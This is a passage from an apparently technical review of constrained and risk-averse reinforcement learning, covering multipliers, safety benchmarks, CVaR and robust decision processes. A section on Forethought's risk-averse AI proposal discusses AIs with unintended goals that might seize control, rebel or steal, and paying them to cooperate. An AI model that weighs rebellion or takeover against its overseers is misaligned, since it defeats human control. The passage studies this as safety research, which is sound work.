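### A direct comparison with fixed weights

Ramirez and colleagues also compared fixed weights with multipliers on their task of sorting 400 points, which had a 70% target. They tried the same 20 numbers first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier.

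| | Fixed weight | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Runs within one point of 70% | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Average probability in the closest run | 75% | 70% |
| Accuracy in that run | 74% | 84% |

The 15 successful step sizes ranged from about 0.002 to 100. One of the five failures had a step size of zero, so its multiplier never moved. The other four used step sizes too small for the multiplier to rise far enough in 10,000 updates.

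In nearly all the successful runs, the multiplier ended at 1.83, between two of the fixed weights tested, 1 and 2.15. The experiment therefore shows that the step size was much easier to choose than the weight, but it doesn't show that every fixed weight would fail. The multiplier added only about 5% to the running time in this experiment and under 2% in the one with handwritten digits.

This was an easy test because the model was small and training measured the constraint on all 400 points at every update. Larger systems estimate the cost from a sample, and rare harms make that estimate very noisy. If the delivery robot measures its cost over ten trips on the fast road, about two-thirds of such samples contain no wreck. The estimated cost is then 0, and at a step size of 0.1 the multiplier falls by 0.2, even though the road's true mean cost is twice the limit. One wreck in ten trips puts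 the estimate at 10 and raises the multiplier by 0.8. Larger samples or smaller steps would reduce these swings, but the multiplier would take longer to respond to a real violation.

### Several limits at once

Multipliers should be most useful when there are several limits, because each extra limit greatly increases the number of possible combinations of fixed weights. Roy and colleagues tested this with the game character that had to look at a marker and stay out of lava. It also had to reach a goal and keep some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven fixed weights for each requirement.

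| Requirements | Training runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well at the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | Two met both requirements and did well at the task |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did well at the task |

With multipliers, the character learned to reach the goal under each of five limits separately. When Roy and colleagues imposed all five together, it met the limits but stopped making progress towards the goal, because any move towards better performance would have broken at least one limit on the way.

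They solved this by also requiring the character to reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and they gave this requirement its own multiplier. This was enough for the character to learn the task and meet the five limits. Learning was much faster when the success multiplier could also increase the weight on the ordinary reward, which gives credit for progress as well as for arriving. The same approach worked with four limits on a larger and more realistic map, though training took up to 50 million steps.

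A success requirement can also make the problem impossible to solve. If the delivery robot must deliver every parcel and keep its mean cost below 0.2, no policy can meet both requirements, because even the slow road has a mean cost of 0.5. Both multipliers would keep rising indefinitely. Ramirez and colleagues suggest treating a multiplier that never stops growing as a warning that the system can't meet the limit.

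Roy and colleagues tested the effect of such a limit. For 7.5 million steps, they required the character never to touch the ground, and then they replaced this with a limit it could meet. The multiplier grew so large during the impossible phase that learning collapsed. Training stayed stable when they rescaled the multipliers and the reward weight to always add up to 1.

In *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues describe a small wheeled robot that succeeded on about 95% of its trips but wasted time on habits such as turning back and forth on the spot. Ordinary primal-dual training was unstable and tended to reduce the cost at the expense of the task, so they made the weights add up to 1 and gave the reward at least half.

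This cap protects the task, but it also means that a unit of cost can never count for more than a unit of reward. If meeting the limit requires a larger multiplier than the cap allows, the hard constraint becomes a soft one again. The delivery robot, for example, would need a multiplier of 1.43 to meet its limit of 2, so under the cap it would always take the fast road unless the designer first rescaled the costs.

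Damping also becomes harder to tune. In a task with several interacting limits, *LOCU* (2026) tested a range of PID settings similar to those Stooke and colleagues used. Only a narrow part of the range kept the costs fairly steady near their limits.

### Results from recent benchmarks

Researchers now mostly use Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared 12 methods on nine of its tasks, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. In the Ant and Hopper tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost for going too fast. In the two Goal tasks, it has to reach a series of places without entering unsafe areas. Each entry below gives the reward, then the cost.

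| Method | Ant | Hopper | Car Goal | Point Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multiplier | 3,134 / 24.3 | 607 / 22.6 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 21.8 / 22.0 |
| PID multiplier | 3,190 / 25.3 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 6.4 / 25.1 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 2,961 / 24.5 | 1,230 / 23.6 | 26.0 / 25.0 | 23.1 / 24.3 |
| CPO | 3,056 / 19.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 22.6 / 26.9 |
| CSPO | 3,232 / 24.5 | 1,692 / 7.1 | 27.1 / 24.0 | 23.8 / 23.7 |

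In Hopper, agents trained with the PID multiplier earned more than twice as much reward as those trained with the plain one, but in the Goal tasks they earned less than a third as much. With each multiplier, agents ended above the limit in four of the nine tasks, though often only slightly.

CSPO, the researchers' own method, stayed within the limit in all nine tasks. It adds a temporary extra penalty while the cost is too high. The more sharply the cost responds to changes in the policy, the gentler the correction, to avoid overshooting. In the HalfCheetah task, however, the PID multiplier also met the limit and earned a higher reward than CSPO (2,798 versus 2,008). The results come from five training runs per method, and the researchers used different CSPO settings for the movement and navigation tasks.

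Methods do worse when the requirement is stricter than a limit on an average. *SB-TRPO* (2025) measured the share of episodes that were completely safe. In Point Goal, 86% of CPO's episodes were completely safe, but its reward was negative, so it had learned to avoid danger without doing the task. The method *SB-TRPO* introduces earned a positive reward, but only 68% of its episodes were completely safe.

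Robot simulations also leave out much of what makes industrial problems difficult. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) contains nine planning problems, such as deciding which power stations to run or how to blend fuels to meet quality standards. These combine on-off decisions with continuous quantities and many interlocking limits. Existing algorithms could handle some of the problems, but the researchers report that others exposed fundamental limitations.

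### Violations during training

Policies used earlier in training may break the limit even when the final policy meets it. The delivery robot spends its first eight rounds on the fast road while the multiplier is still rising. If each round has 100 trips, the robot has about 32 wrecks in those rounds. Those wrecks hardly matter in a simulator but would be unacceptable on a real street.

Starting with a high multiplier helps. If it started at 5, the ceiling calculated earlier, the robot would take the slow road for 24 rounds while the multiplier came down, but would then begin to alternate between the roads. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore warns against treating a multiplier as a hard safety filter, and advises that physical systems often need separate safeguards during both training and use.

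Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the problem and tested an alternative that requires every policy run during training to meet the limits, including the slightly altered policies tried out to see which changes help. Their method combines a logarithmic barrier with a restriction that lets each update use at most half of the policy's remaining margin. With a cost limit of 2, a delivery robot that started parked, at zero cost, could reach a mean cost of at most 1 after one update, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three. Because human judgements are noisy, the method uses a cautious estimate of the margin.

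In a small artificial problem with three limits, between 66% and 69% of the policies from a standard primal-dual method broke at least one limit, depending on the amount of noise. None of the policies from the barrier method did. Chen and colleagues then trained a small language model to be helpful while keeping harm within a limit, with these results:

| | Primal-dual | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that broke the limit | 43.5% | 0% |
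| Final helpfulness, from a start of 2.39 | 2.94 | 2.74 |

The barrier method gave up more than a third of the gain in helpfulness. Exceeding the limit explains only part of the primal-dual method's advantage, because the policies that met the limit still averaged 2.86. The experiment was very limited, since it adjusted only eight parameters and used simulated human judgements.

The guarantee holds only with high probability, and the barrier again needs a safe policy to start from. The method also needs a lot of human feedback. The main term in the number of human judgements grows as 1/ε^8, where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward, so halving ε would take about 256 times as many judgements.

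## Penalising rare and severe outcomes

A limit on mean cost can't distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones. A limit of 2 on the delivery robot's mean cost allows both the alley, which never causes anything worse than a scrape, and the earlier mixture of fast and slow roads, which sometimes wrecks the robot.

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) tests learning methods on a betting game where the average is even more misleading. The player starts with 16 tokens, bets a share of them in each of six rounds, and has an 80% chance of winning each bet. Betting everything in every round gives the highest average result, about 268 tokens, but leaves the player with nothing in 74% of games, because a single loss takes all their tokens.

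### Ways to measure risk

To rule out such policies, the designer can replace the mean cost with a measure of risk. Let X be the total cost of a single run, which varies by chance. The mean-variance measure adds a penalty for spread:

E[X] + k · Var(X)

Var(X) is the average squared distance of the cost from its mean, and k sets how much the spread matters. This measure has a serious fault, because it also penalises unexpectedly good results. Suppose someone widens the alley so that the robot scrapes itself on only half of its trips. The cost is now 0 or 2 instead of always 2, so no trip is worse than before. The mean falls from 2 to 1, but the variance rises from 0 to 1. With k = 2, the old alley scores 2 and the wider one scores 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, so the old alley gets the better score even though the robot scrapes itself there on every trip.

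Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) note in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* that mean-variance measures underestimate the risk of rare catastrophes. For example, a road with a penalty of 0 or 20, each equally likely, has a mean penalty of 10 and a variance of 100. A road with a penalty of about 9 on 99% of trips and 109.5 on the other 1% has the same mean and variance.

The exponential or entropic measure gives large costs much more weight than small ones:

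(1/β) · log E[e^(βX)]

A larger β means more aversion to risk. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) describes exponential risk as one of the earliest risk measures for step-by-step decisions, dating from 1972, and says that its parameter is often hard to choose. For the delivery robot, the slow road is less risky than the alley if β is below about 0.024 and riskier if β is above that, and few designers would have an opinion about which side of that number β should be on.

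Value at risk (VaR) is easier to interpret. It is the cost that a run exceeds with a probability of at most α:

VaR(α) = the smallest x for which P(X > x) ≤ α

A limit on VaR is a limit on the chance of failure, like those in the earlier section on measurement. Chow and colleagues consider it particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. However, VaR doesn't measure how bad the results beyond the threshold are. At α = 5%, the fast road has a VaR of 0 because only 4% of its trips incur any loss, however large those losses are.

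CVaR, the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases, takes those results into account. It is the average of all the VaRs from the very worst case up to α:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) · ∫ VaR(u) du, for u from 0 to α

Spectral risk measures generalise this. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, who apply them to language models, define them as a weighted average of all possible costs, ranked from best to worst:

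∫ Q(q) · φ(q) dq, for q from 0 to 1

Q(q) is the cost at rank q, so Q(0.5) is the median. The risk measure is a weighted average of these costs, with weights φ(q) that integrate to 1 and never fall as the cost gets worse. Equal weights give the mean. A weight of 0 on the best 95% of cases and 20 on the rest gives CVaR at 5%. A weight of 2q rises steadily from best case to worst and gives the average cost of the worse of two trips chosen independently at random.

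| Measure | Fast road | Narrow alley | Slow road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 384 | 0 | 49.75 |
| Exponential, β = 0.01 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Exponential, β = 0.05 | 38.6 | 2 | 11.0 |
| VaR at 5% | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CVaR at 5% | 80 | 2 | 10 |
| Spectral, weight 2q | 7.8 | 2 | 1.0 |

### Coherent measures

Financial mathematicians call a risk measure coherent if it meets four conditions:

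- If one option costs at least as much as another in every case, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding a certain cost of 5 raises the risk by 5.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- The risk of two activities together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

The wider alley example shows that the mean-variance measure fails the first condition. The exponential measure fails the third because, with β = 0.01, doubling the fast road's costs more than triples its risk, from 6.6 to 22.8.

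VaR fails the fourth condition. A single robot on the fast road has a VaR of 0 at 5%. If two robots take it independently, the chance of at least one wreck is 7.84%, so the VaR for the pair is 100. An operator who approves robots one at a time could therefore judge each one free of risk and still end up with a risky fleet. CVaR and the other spectral measures meet all four conditions. CVaR also equals the worst mean cost over a certain set of altered probabilities, which connects it to the robust objectives in the next section.

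### The robot's worst 5% of trips

On the fast road, the worst 5% of trips are the 4% that end in a wreck and 1% that have zero cost, so CVaR is (4 × 100 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 80. On the slow road, wrecks make up a tenth of the worst 5%, so CVaR is 10. The alley has a cost of 2 on every trip, so its CVaR is 2. The alley therefore has the lowest CVaR of the three routes, although the slow road has the lowest mean cost. The mixture of fast and slow roads has a wreck on 2% of trips and a CVaR of 40, twenty times the alley's.

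Subtracting w · CVaR from the reward gives the fast road a score of 10 − 80w, the alley 6 − 2w and the slow road 5 − 10w. The alley scores highest for any weight between about 0.05 and 3. If the penalty were on mean cost instead, no weight would give the alley the highest score. Choosing a route at random can't beat the best single route's score, because the CVaR of a mixture is never lower than the weighted average of the CVaRs of its parts.

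A limitation of CVaR is that it ranks options just as the mean does when harms are rarer than α. For both the fast road and the slow road, all of the harm falls within the worst 5% of trips, so CVaR at 5% is exactly twenty times the mean. CVaR at 5% is also the same for a 0.5% chance of a cost of 100 as for a 5% chance of a cost of 10, because averaging over the tail can obscure a very severe outcome, just as averaging over all trips can.

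### Training on the worst runs

CVaR looks awkward to train on because the policy determines which runs count as the worst. A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev, which Chow and colleagues use, avoids identifying them in advance:

CVaR(α) = the minimum over y of  [ y + (1/α) · E[max(0, X − y)] ]

For the fast road at 5%, y = 0 gives 20 × 0.04 × 100 = 80, and y = 10 gives 10 + 20 × 0.04 × 90 = 82. The minimum is 80, reached at y = 0, which is the VaR. For any fixed y, the bracket contains an ordinary average, so training can estimate it from samples and improve the policy in the usual way.

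Tamar and colleagues turned the definition of CVaR into a training method for policies with adjustable parameters. In terms of costs, it repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy N times and record the total cost of each run.
2. Sort the runs and keep the worst αN. The lowest cost among them is the estimate of VaR.
3. Subtract that estimate from the cost of each of these runs to get its excess.
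4. Work out which change in the parameters would make each of these runs less likely, multiply it by the run's excess, and average the results.
5. Change the parameters slightly in that direction.

Changing the policy also changes which runs are among the worst, and the subtraction in step 3 corrects for this. Tamar and colleagues show that without this correction the estimated direction can be wrong by any amount, even with unlimited data. A small bias remains after the subtraction because the VaR is itself an estimate, but their bound on this bias halves when the number of runs quadruples.

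Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 trips on the fast road and has four wrecks. At α = 5%, the worst five trips cost 100, 100, 100, 100 and 0, so the estimated VaR is 0. Each wreck has an excess of 100 over the VaR, and the update makes the fast road less likely.

Chow and colleagues extended this kind of training to handle a limit on CVaR. Their method adjusts the policy, y and a multiplier together. They proved that it converges to a policy that no small change can improve, though a better one may exist.

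Distributional learning estimates the whole distribution of future costs from each situation instead of just the mean. A network might output 20 numbers, each estimating the cost at a different percentile. For the cost that only 5% of runs exceed, the training loss is 0.95 for each unit by which the estimate is too low and 0.05 for each unit by which it is too high. The total loss is lowest when exactly 5% of results exceed the estimate. The policy can then choose actions based on the high-cost end of the distribution.

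### Few bad runs and many wasted good ones

Training on the tail needs a lot of data. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* points out that the effective number of samples is the tail fraction times the number of runs. To get 100 effective samples, the designer needs 2,000 runs at α = 5% and 10,000 at 1%. Even 2,000 trips on the slow road would include only about ten wrecks, and a CVaR estimate from those trips would typically be off by about 3, when the true value is 10.

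Tamar and colleagues reduced this problem with importance sampling, which generates more of the bad cases and then corrects for their extra frequency. Engineers need some control over what causes the bad cases, which is easier to get in a simulator than on a street. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of measuring a finished policy's CVaR. Where engineers can sample the parts of a process separately, they run a small pilot study to estimate how much each part affects the tail, then take most of the remaining samples from the parts with the largest effect.

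Discarding the other 95% of runs also removes successes that an untrained policy could learn from, a problem researchers call "blindness to success". If one run reaches the goal and the rest fail, the successful run is not in the tail, so it has no effect on the policy.

Learning can also stop when the worst runs are all equally bad. If the robot has five or more wrecks in its 100 trips on the fast road, the worst five trips all cost 100 and none has any excess, so the policy doesn't change. This happens in about 37% of such batches, the ones with the most wrecks. Tamar and colleagues assume that results vary continuously, which rules out exact ties, but Mead and colleagues note that ties can occur in tasks with only a few possible rewards.

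Mead and colleagues keep every run but cap its total reward, so the policy gains nothing from exceeding the cap but can still learn that reaching the goal is better than wandering around. They prove that if the cap equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy, the capped problem has the same solution as the original one. That value isn't known in advance, so they estimate it from recent runs during training and keep the cap at or above a chosen minimum.

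The test used a maze where a short path to the goal passes a guard and a path about twice as long avoids it. Reaching the goal earns 16 points and each step subtracts 1. The guard is there in 20% of episodes and imposes an average penalty of 32, so the short path does better on average, but the long path does better in the worst 5% of episodes. Each method had six training runs. Return capping and one of the two CVaR gradient methods used PPO, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

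| Method | Learned the long path | Learned the short path | Never learned to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR gradient with PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In the betting game, the standard method learned to bet nothing, much as the delivery robot stays parked when the penalty is too high. Return capping did better but was sensitive to the minimum cap. In the mazes, the theoretically correct minimum gave worse results than a lower one, because the policy settled on the short path before discovering the long one.

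Luo and Delage (2026) report a similar problem in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*. In their maze, with ten training runs and α = 10%, return capping did not consistently learn the safe path, possibly because they had supplied the theoretically correct cap. Their method adds a second training signal, based on VaR, that can use all the runs. This method quickly settled on the safe path. In a version of Lunar Lander where landing on the right adds a random bonus or penalty, only their method learned to land on the left nearly every time.

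These tasks favour such methods because the researchers chose or altered them to make the safe behaviour obvious. Luo and Delage left out two standard walking tasks because policies could earn high rewards while wandering near the start, which made it unclear what caution meant. They also have no proof that their VaR updates lead to the best policy from an arbitrary start.

### Plans that change halfway through

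A policy that minimises CVaR over a whole trip may look wrong partway through. Suppose 10% of trips meet a roadblock and the rest cost nothing. At the roadblock, the robot can take a rough track that always does damage costing 10, or the fast road, which has a 4% chance of a wreck costing 100.

| CVaR at 5% | Rough track | Fast road |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated before setting off | 10 | 8 |
| Calculated at the roadblock | 10 | 80 |

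Before the robot sets off, the fast road is the better plan because only 0.4% of all trips would end in a wreck. At the roadblock, the chance of a wreck is 4%, and the track looks much better. If the robot recalculates there and switches to the track, the worst 5% of its trips will be worse than under the original plan, a problem called time inconsistency. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids it because a plan with the best average outcome from the start also has the best average outcome from each later point.

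The inconsistency means that training can't minimise CVaR one step at a time. The best policy generally depends on what has already happened as well as the current situation. Chow and colleagues therefore add the cost so far to the policy's inputs. This is enough because, for a fixed y, only the part of the total cost above y counts. If a robot's cost so far is well below y, some more damage won't affect the result, but once the cost reaches y, every further unit counts.

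The alternative is dynamic CVaR, which applies the measure again at every step. Its plans are consistent, but its values are hard to interpret. At the roadblock, the fast road has a CVaR of 80. Applying CVaR again to a 10% chance of that 80 gives 80 for the whole trip, ten times the average of the worst 5% of trips. Mead and colleagues warn that dynamic CVaR can make behaviour too cautious or too optimistic. A designer who wants to explain the risk level would probably prefer the whole-trip version, even though the robot may have to stick to a plan that no longer looks best.

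### Choosing the risk level

The designer also has to justify α, and the choice can change which route is safest.

| Worst fraction of trips | Fast road | Narrow alley | Slow road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 25% | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 80 | 2 | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 2 | 100 |

The slow road has the lowest CVaR if α is above 25%, and the alley does if α is below 25%. At 0.5%, the fast and slow roads tie, even though one is eight times as likely to wreck the robot. A small α emphasises severity so strongly that CVaR may not distinguish between likely and unlikely disasters, and estimating it takes far more data. The designer could set α close to the frequency of the harm they most want to prevent, and add a separate limit on how often that harm occurs.

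### Soft maximin for several objectives

A bad result can also hide in an average over objectives. If a system scores well on speed and badly on safety, the sum may still look good. A maximin rule judges each option by its worst objective, but it ignores every gain elsewhere, however large. Soft maximin is a compromise. It transforms each objective with a curve that magnifies losses and shrinks gains, and then adds up the results. One version, called SFELLA, uses

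f(x) = log(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

This is the natural logarithm. The table compares three options, each with a task score and a safety score, where 0 means no harm.

| Option | Task | Safety | Plain sum | Maximin | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 5 | −2 | 3 | −2 | −4.6 |
| Moderate | 5 | −0.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Cautious | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

The plain sum ranks the bold option above the cautious one. Maximin picks the cautious option, which gives up most of the task to avoid a small harm. Soft maximin picks the moderate option and ranks the bold one last.

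The method needs no threshold for each objective, unlike some of the ranking methods described earlier, but it is very sensitive to units. If a change of units made the safety scores ten times smaller, the bold option would score −0.2 for safety and 1.6 in total, more than the cautious option. The choice of scale therefore acts as a weight. The designer also has to decide when to apply the curve. Applying it to the average results would hide rare disasters, whereas applying it to each run before averaging would penalise them heavily, because the curve for losses is the same exponential as in the entropic measure.

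### Training AIs to prefer a small, safe payment

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, argues that developers should train AIs to be risk-averse about gaining resources for themselves, such as money and computing power. A note in Forethought's newsletter distinguishes this from risk-averse reinforcement learning, which makes a system risk-averse about the score used to train it.

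The proposal is a safeguard in case an AI ends up with goals that its developers didn't intend. Such an AI might try to seize control because it has little to lose. Paying it to cooperate would give it something to lose, but the payment could have to be enormous. An AI that wants to maximise its expected resources, and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would cooperate only in exchange for more than half the universe. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would accept far less.

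Forethought recommends constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). In its main example, the value of having w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This value never exceeds 1, so any amount of money, however large, is worth less than twice as much to the AI as $100. The formula ranks gambles in the same way as the exponential risk measure, applied to gains instead of costs. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, calculate that a 50% chance of $100 is worth about $38 to such an AI. It would choose a guaranteed $40 over that gamble, but would choose the gamble over a guaranteed $5.

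Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion would succeed with probability p and that failure would leave it with nothing. It also thinks that people would pay it x dollars for cooperating with probability q, and otherwise break their promise. Cooperation is the better choice when q · u(x) is greater than p, which requires

x > −100 · log(1 − p/q)

For a 50% chance of a successful rebellion, this gives the following payments:

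| Chance that people pay | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 49% | No amount is enough |
| 51% | $394 |
| 60% | $180 |
| 90% | $82 |

Forethought works through the 51% case and estimates that $394 amounts to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year. It recommends paying much more, both to leave a margin for error and because AIs might deserve it.

Forethought acknowledges that the argument works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to receive the payment than to succeed in a rebellion. An AI nearly certain of success would rebel whatever anyone offered. Forethought expects less powerful AIs to come first, and suggests paying them to reveal their real goals and to help make later systems safe. One reader of the newsletter objected that this could remove the warning signs, because if weaker AIs accept payment instead of attempting a rebellion, the first attempt might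 come from an AI that nobody can stop. Paying AIs to reveal their goals would partly answer this objection, but only if they revealed them honestly.

Too much risk aversion would also be dangerous. Suppose an AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of a $394 payment or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It would cooperate with the coefficient of 0.01 in the formula above, but steal with a coefficient of 0.1, because it would then care about little except the chance of getting something. There is more room to err by setting the coefficient too low. An AI with a coefficient 10,000 times smaller than 0.01 would need a payment of about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be affordable for a very capable system.

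Risk aversion could make an AI less useful if the AI also cared strongly about the state of the world. For example, an AI that wanted only to increase human welfare might refuse an instruction with large expected benefits because following it would slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe. Forethought therefore advises against combining constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with an otherwise unconstrained goal of maximising welfare, and considers CARA a better fit for AIs that follow instructions within set rules.

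Forethought gives two main reasons for choosing CARA over other kinds of risk aversion. First, a CARA agent makes the same choices however rich it is, so trainers can tell which choice to reward without knowing what the AI already has or expects to receive. Second, an AI is less likely to reason its way out of CARA. Many risk-averse agents would reject a single gamble but accept it if they could repeat it often enough, whereas a CARA agent that rejects each of a set of independent gambles also rejects the whole set.

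The greatest practical uncertainty is whether a preference that developers train with small sums would hold when the prize is control of the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026) reports a first test. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on low-stakes gambles and then offered it gambles with astronomically high stakes. It chose the safe "cooperate" option 2.45% of the time before training, about 65% after training on worked examples, and about 67% with the best method. Even then, a model that makes the wrong choice a third of the time would be a weak safeguard against a single decisive gamble. The choices were also hypothetical, so they may not predict what an AI would do with a real opportunity.

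Dhoot and colleagues described the preference instead of demonstrating it. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to respond as if the description were always in their instructions. The target preference is extreme. In one test question, an AI with $70,000 can take an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and it loses everything if the gamble fails. The correct choice under CARA is the gamble for $28,000, although the other has an average gain nearly 48 times as large.

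The researchers also changed the format of the questions, for example replacing percentages with words such as "likely". On the reformatted questions, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models gave the CARA answer 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked answers or comparisons in the original format. For the two Gemma models, these older methods did as well or better.

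As a side effect of the training, all four models became more inclined to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious. On questions designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion, it turned down every gamble it should have accepted.

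## Planning for errors in the model or the objective

The risk measures in the previous section take the probabilities of harm as known. If the designer believes the fast road wrecks the robot on 4% of trips but the true rate is 8%, the designer will calculate a CVaR at 5% of 80 when the true value is 100. More data can reduce uncertainty about the rate, but it cannot remove the chance of a wreck. A robust objective guards against such errors by scoring each policy under the worst model in its uncertainty set.

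Suppose the penalty weight is 1 and the designer thinks the damage could be up to k times the estimate, with the same factor for every route. More damage can only lower the score, so the worst case is the full factor k, and the robust score is R − k · C.

This is the linear penalty with a weight of k, so the scores are the ones calculated earlier. The fast road wins at k = 1, the slow road at k = 3 and staying parked at k = 12, and the alley never wins. The penalty weight and k need different justifications, though, because the weight expresses how much damage matters, while k expresses how far the estimate might be wrong.

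Many robot designers handle uncertainty about the model by randomly varying simulator details, such as friction, between training runs and looking for the policy with the best average score. If the delivery robot trained equally often with k at 1, 3 and 12, the average factor would be 5.33, and the slow road would win with a score of 5 − 0.5 × 5.33 = 2.33. A robust objective over the same three simulators would keep the robot parked, because the slow road scores −1 in the harshest one. Averaging lets good results in most simulators offset a very bad result in another, and its outcome depends on how often each simulator appears. The robust objective doesn't depend on those frequencies, but a single implausible simulator can determine the policy.

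### Robust decision processes

The standard framework for tasks with many steps is the robust Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of what happens next can take any value in an uncertainty set. Grand-Clément traces the idea to 1973 and credits the version described here to separate 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

Ordinary methods find the value of each situation with the Bellman update, which adds the reward for the best action to the discounted value of whatever situation follows. The robust version also takes a minimum over the set:

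V(s) = max over a of { min over p in U(s, a) of  Σ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] }

V(s) is the best total that a policy can guarantee from situation s. U(s, a) is the set of plausible probabilities after action a, and p(s′) is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Guess a value for every situation.
2. For each situation and action, find the probabilities in the set that give the lowest total.
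3. Set each situation's value to that of its best action under those probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so if γ is 0.9, 22 rounds remove about 90% of it.

Step 2 can treat each situation separately only if the set is rectangular, which means that the adversary's choice in one situation doesn't restrict its choice in any other. Without this assumption, even finding the worst case for a single fixed policy can be NP-hard. According to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the updates can still take too much computation for practical use when the set is rectangular.

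Rectangular sets can also be too pessimistic. Suppose a trip worth 5 has two stretches. The first causes damage of 3 in wet weather and none in dry weather, and the second does the reverse. The weather is the same throughout the trip, so the total damage is always 3 and the trip scores 2. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose wet weather for the first stretch and dry weather for the second. The damage is then 6 and the trip scores −1, so the robot stays parked.

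A policy may also be able to learn which model is true as it acts. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the system repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the designer doesn't know which is which. With γ = 0.9, a policy without memory can guarantee a total of only 2.37, by choosing at random each time. A policy that tries one action at random and then sticks with whichever works can guarantee 4.29. If each action had its own separate set, as in the formula above, the adversary could make both lead to nothing, so no policy could guarantee any reward.

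One compromise is to limit how many times the adversary can depart from the estimated model during a run. The robot could then plan for, say, two unusually bad stretches of road instead of bad conditions along the whole route. It has to count the bad stretches it has already met, so the method works only if the robot can recognise them.

### Setting the size of the set from data

A typical uncertainty set contains all the probabilities within some distance of the estimates, and the designer can allow a smaller distance for events with more data. Grand-Clément justifies sizing the set this way by explaining that if it has a 95% chance of containing the true model, the robust policy has at least a 95% chance of matching or beating its worst-case score.

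Suppose the delivery robot has made the same number of trips on the fast and slow roads, with about as many wrecks as the estimates predict. For each road, the designer can calculate an upper limit on the wreck rate, using a standard method whose limits are at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. At a penalty weight of 1, these limits give the following worst-case scores:

| Trips on each road | Upper limit, fast road | Upper limit, slow road | Score, fast road | Score, slow road |
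|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.1% | 5.8% | −2.1 | −0.8 |
| 200 | 7.1% | 2.3% | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 2,000 | 4.8% | 0.8% | 5.2 | 4.2 |

If the designer is sure that every trip through the alley causes a scrape costing 2 and nothing worse, the alley's score stays at 4. The alley is then the best option after 50 or 200 trips on each road, but the fast road is best after 2,000. Unlike a common factor k, margins based on data can favour the alley because its cost is the least uncertain.

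If the robot has made only 50 trips through the alley, all without a wreck, the true wreck rate there could still be as high as 5.8%. Allowing for that lowers the alley's score to about −1.7, so after 50 trips on each route the robot stays parked. With no data, the set would have to include a 100% wreck rate on every route, and the robot would never leave. A larger set makes the guarantee more likely to hold but lowers the score it guarantees, and if the set is large enough, the robot does nothing.

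The limits also depend on future trips resembling past ones. If the robot collected its data in summer, the true winter wreck rate may lie outside the set, however many trips it made.

### CVaR as a worst case over altered probabilities

CVaR at 5% equals the worst mean cost when an adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1 / 0.05 = 20, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. On the fast road, the adversary raises the chance of a wreck from 4% to 80%, so the mean cost is 0.8 × 100 = 80, the same as the CVaR calculated earlier. On the slow road, the chance of a wreck rises from 0.5% to 10%, so the mean cost is 10. The alley has only one outcome, so its mean cost stays at 2.

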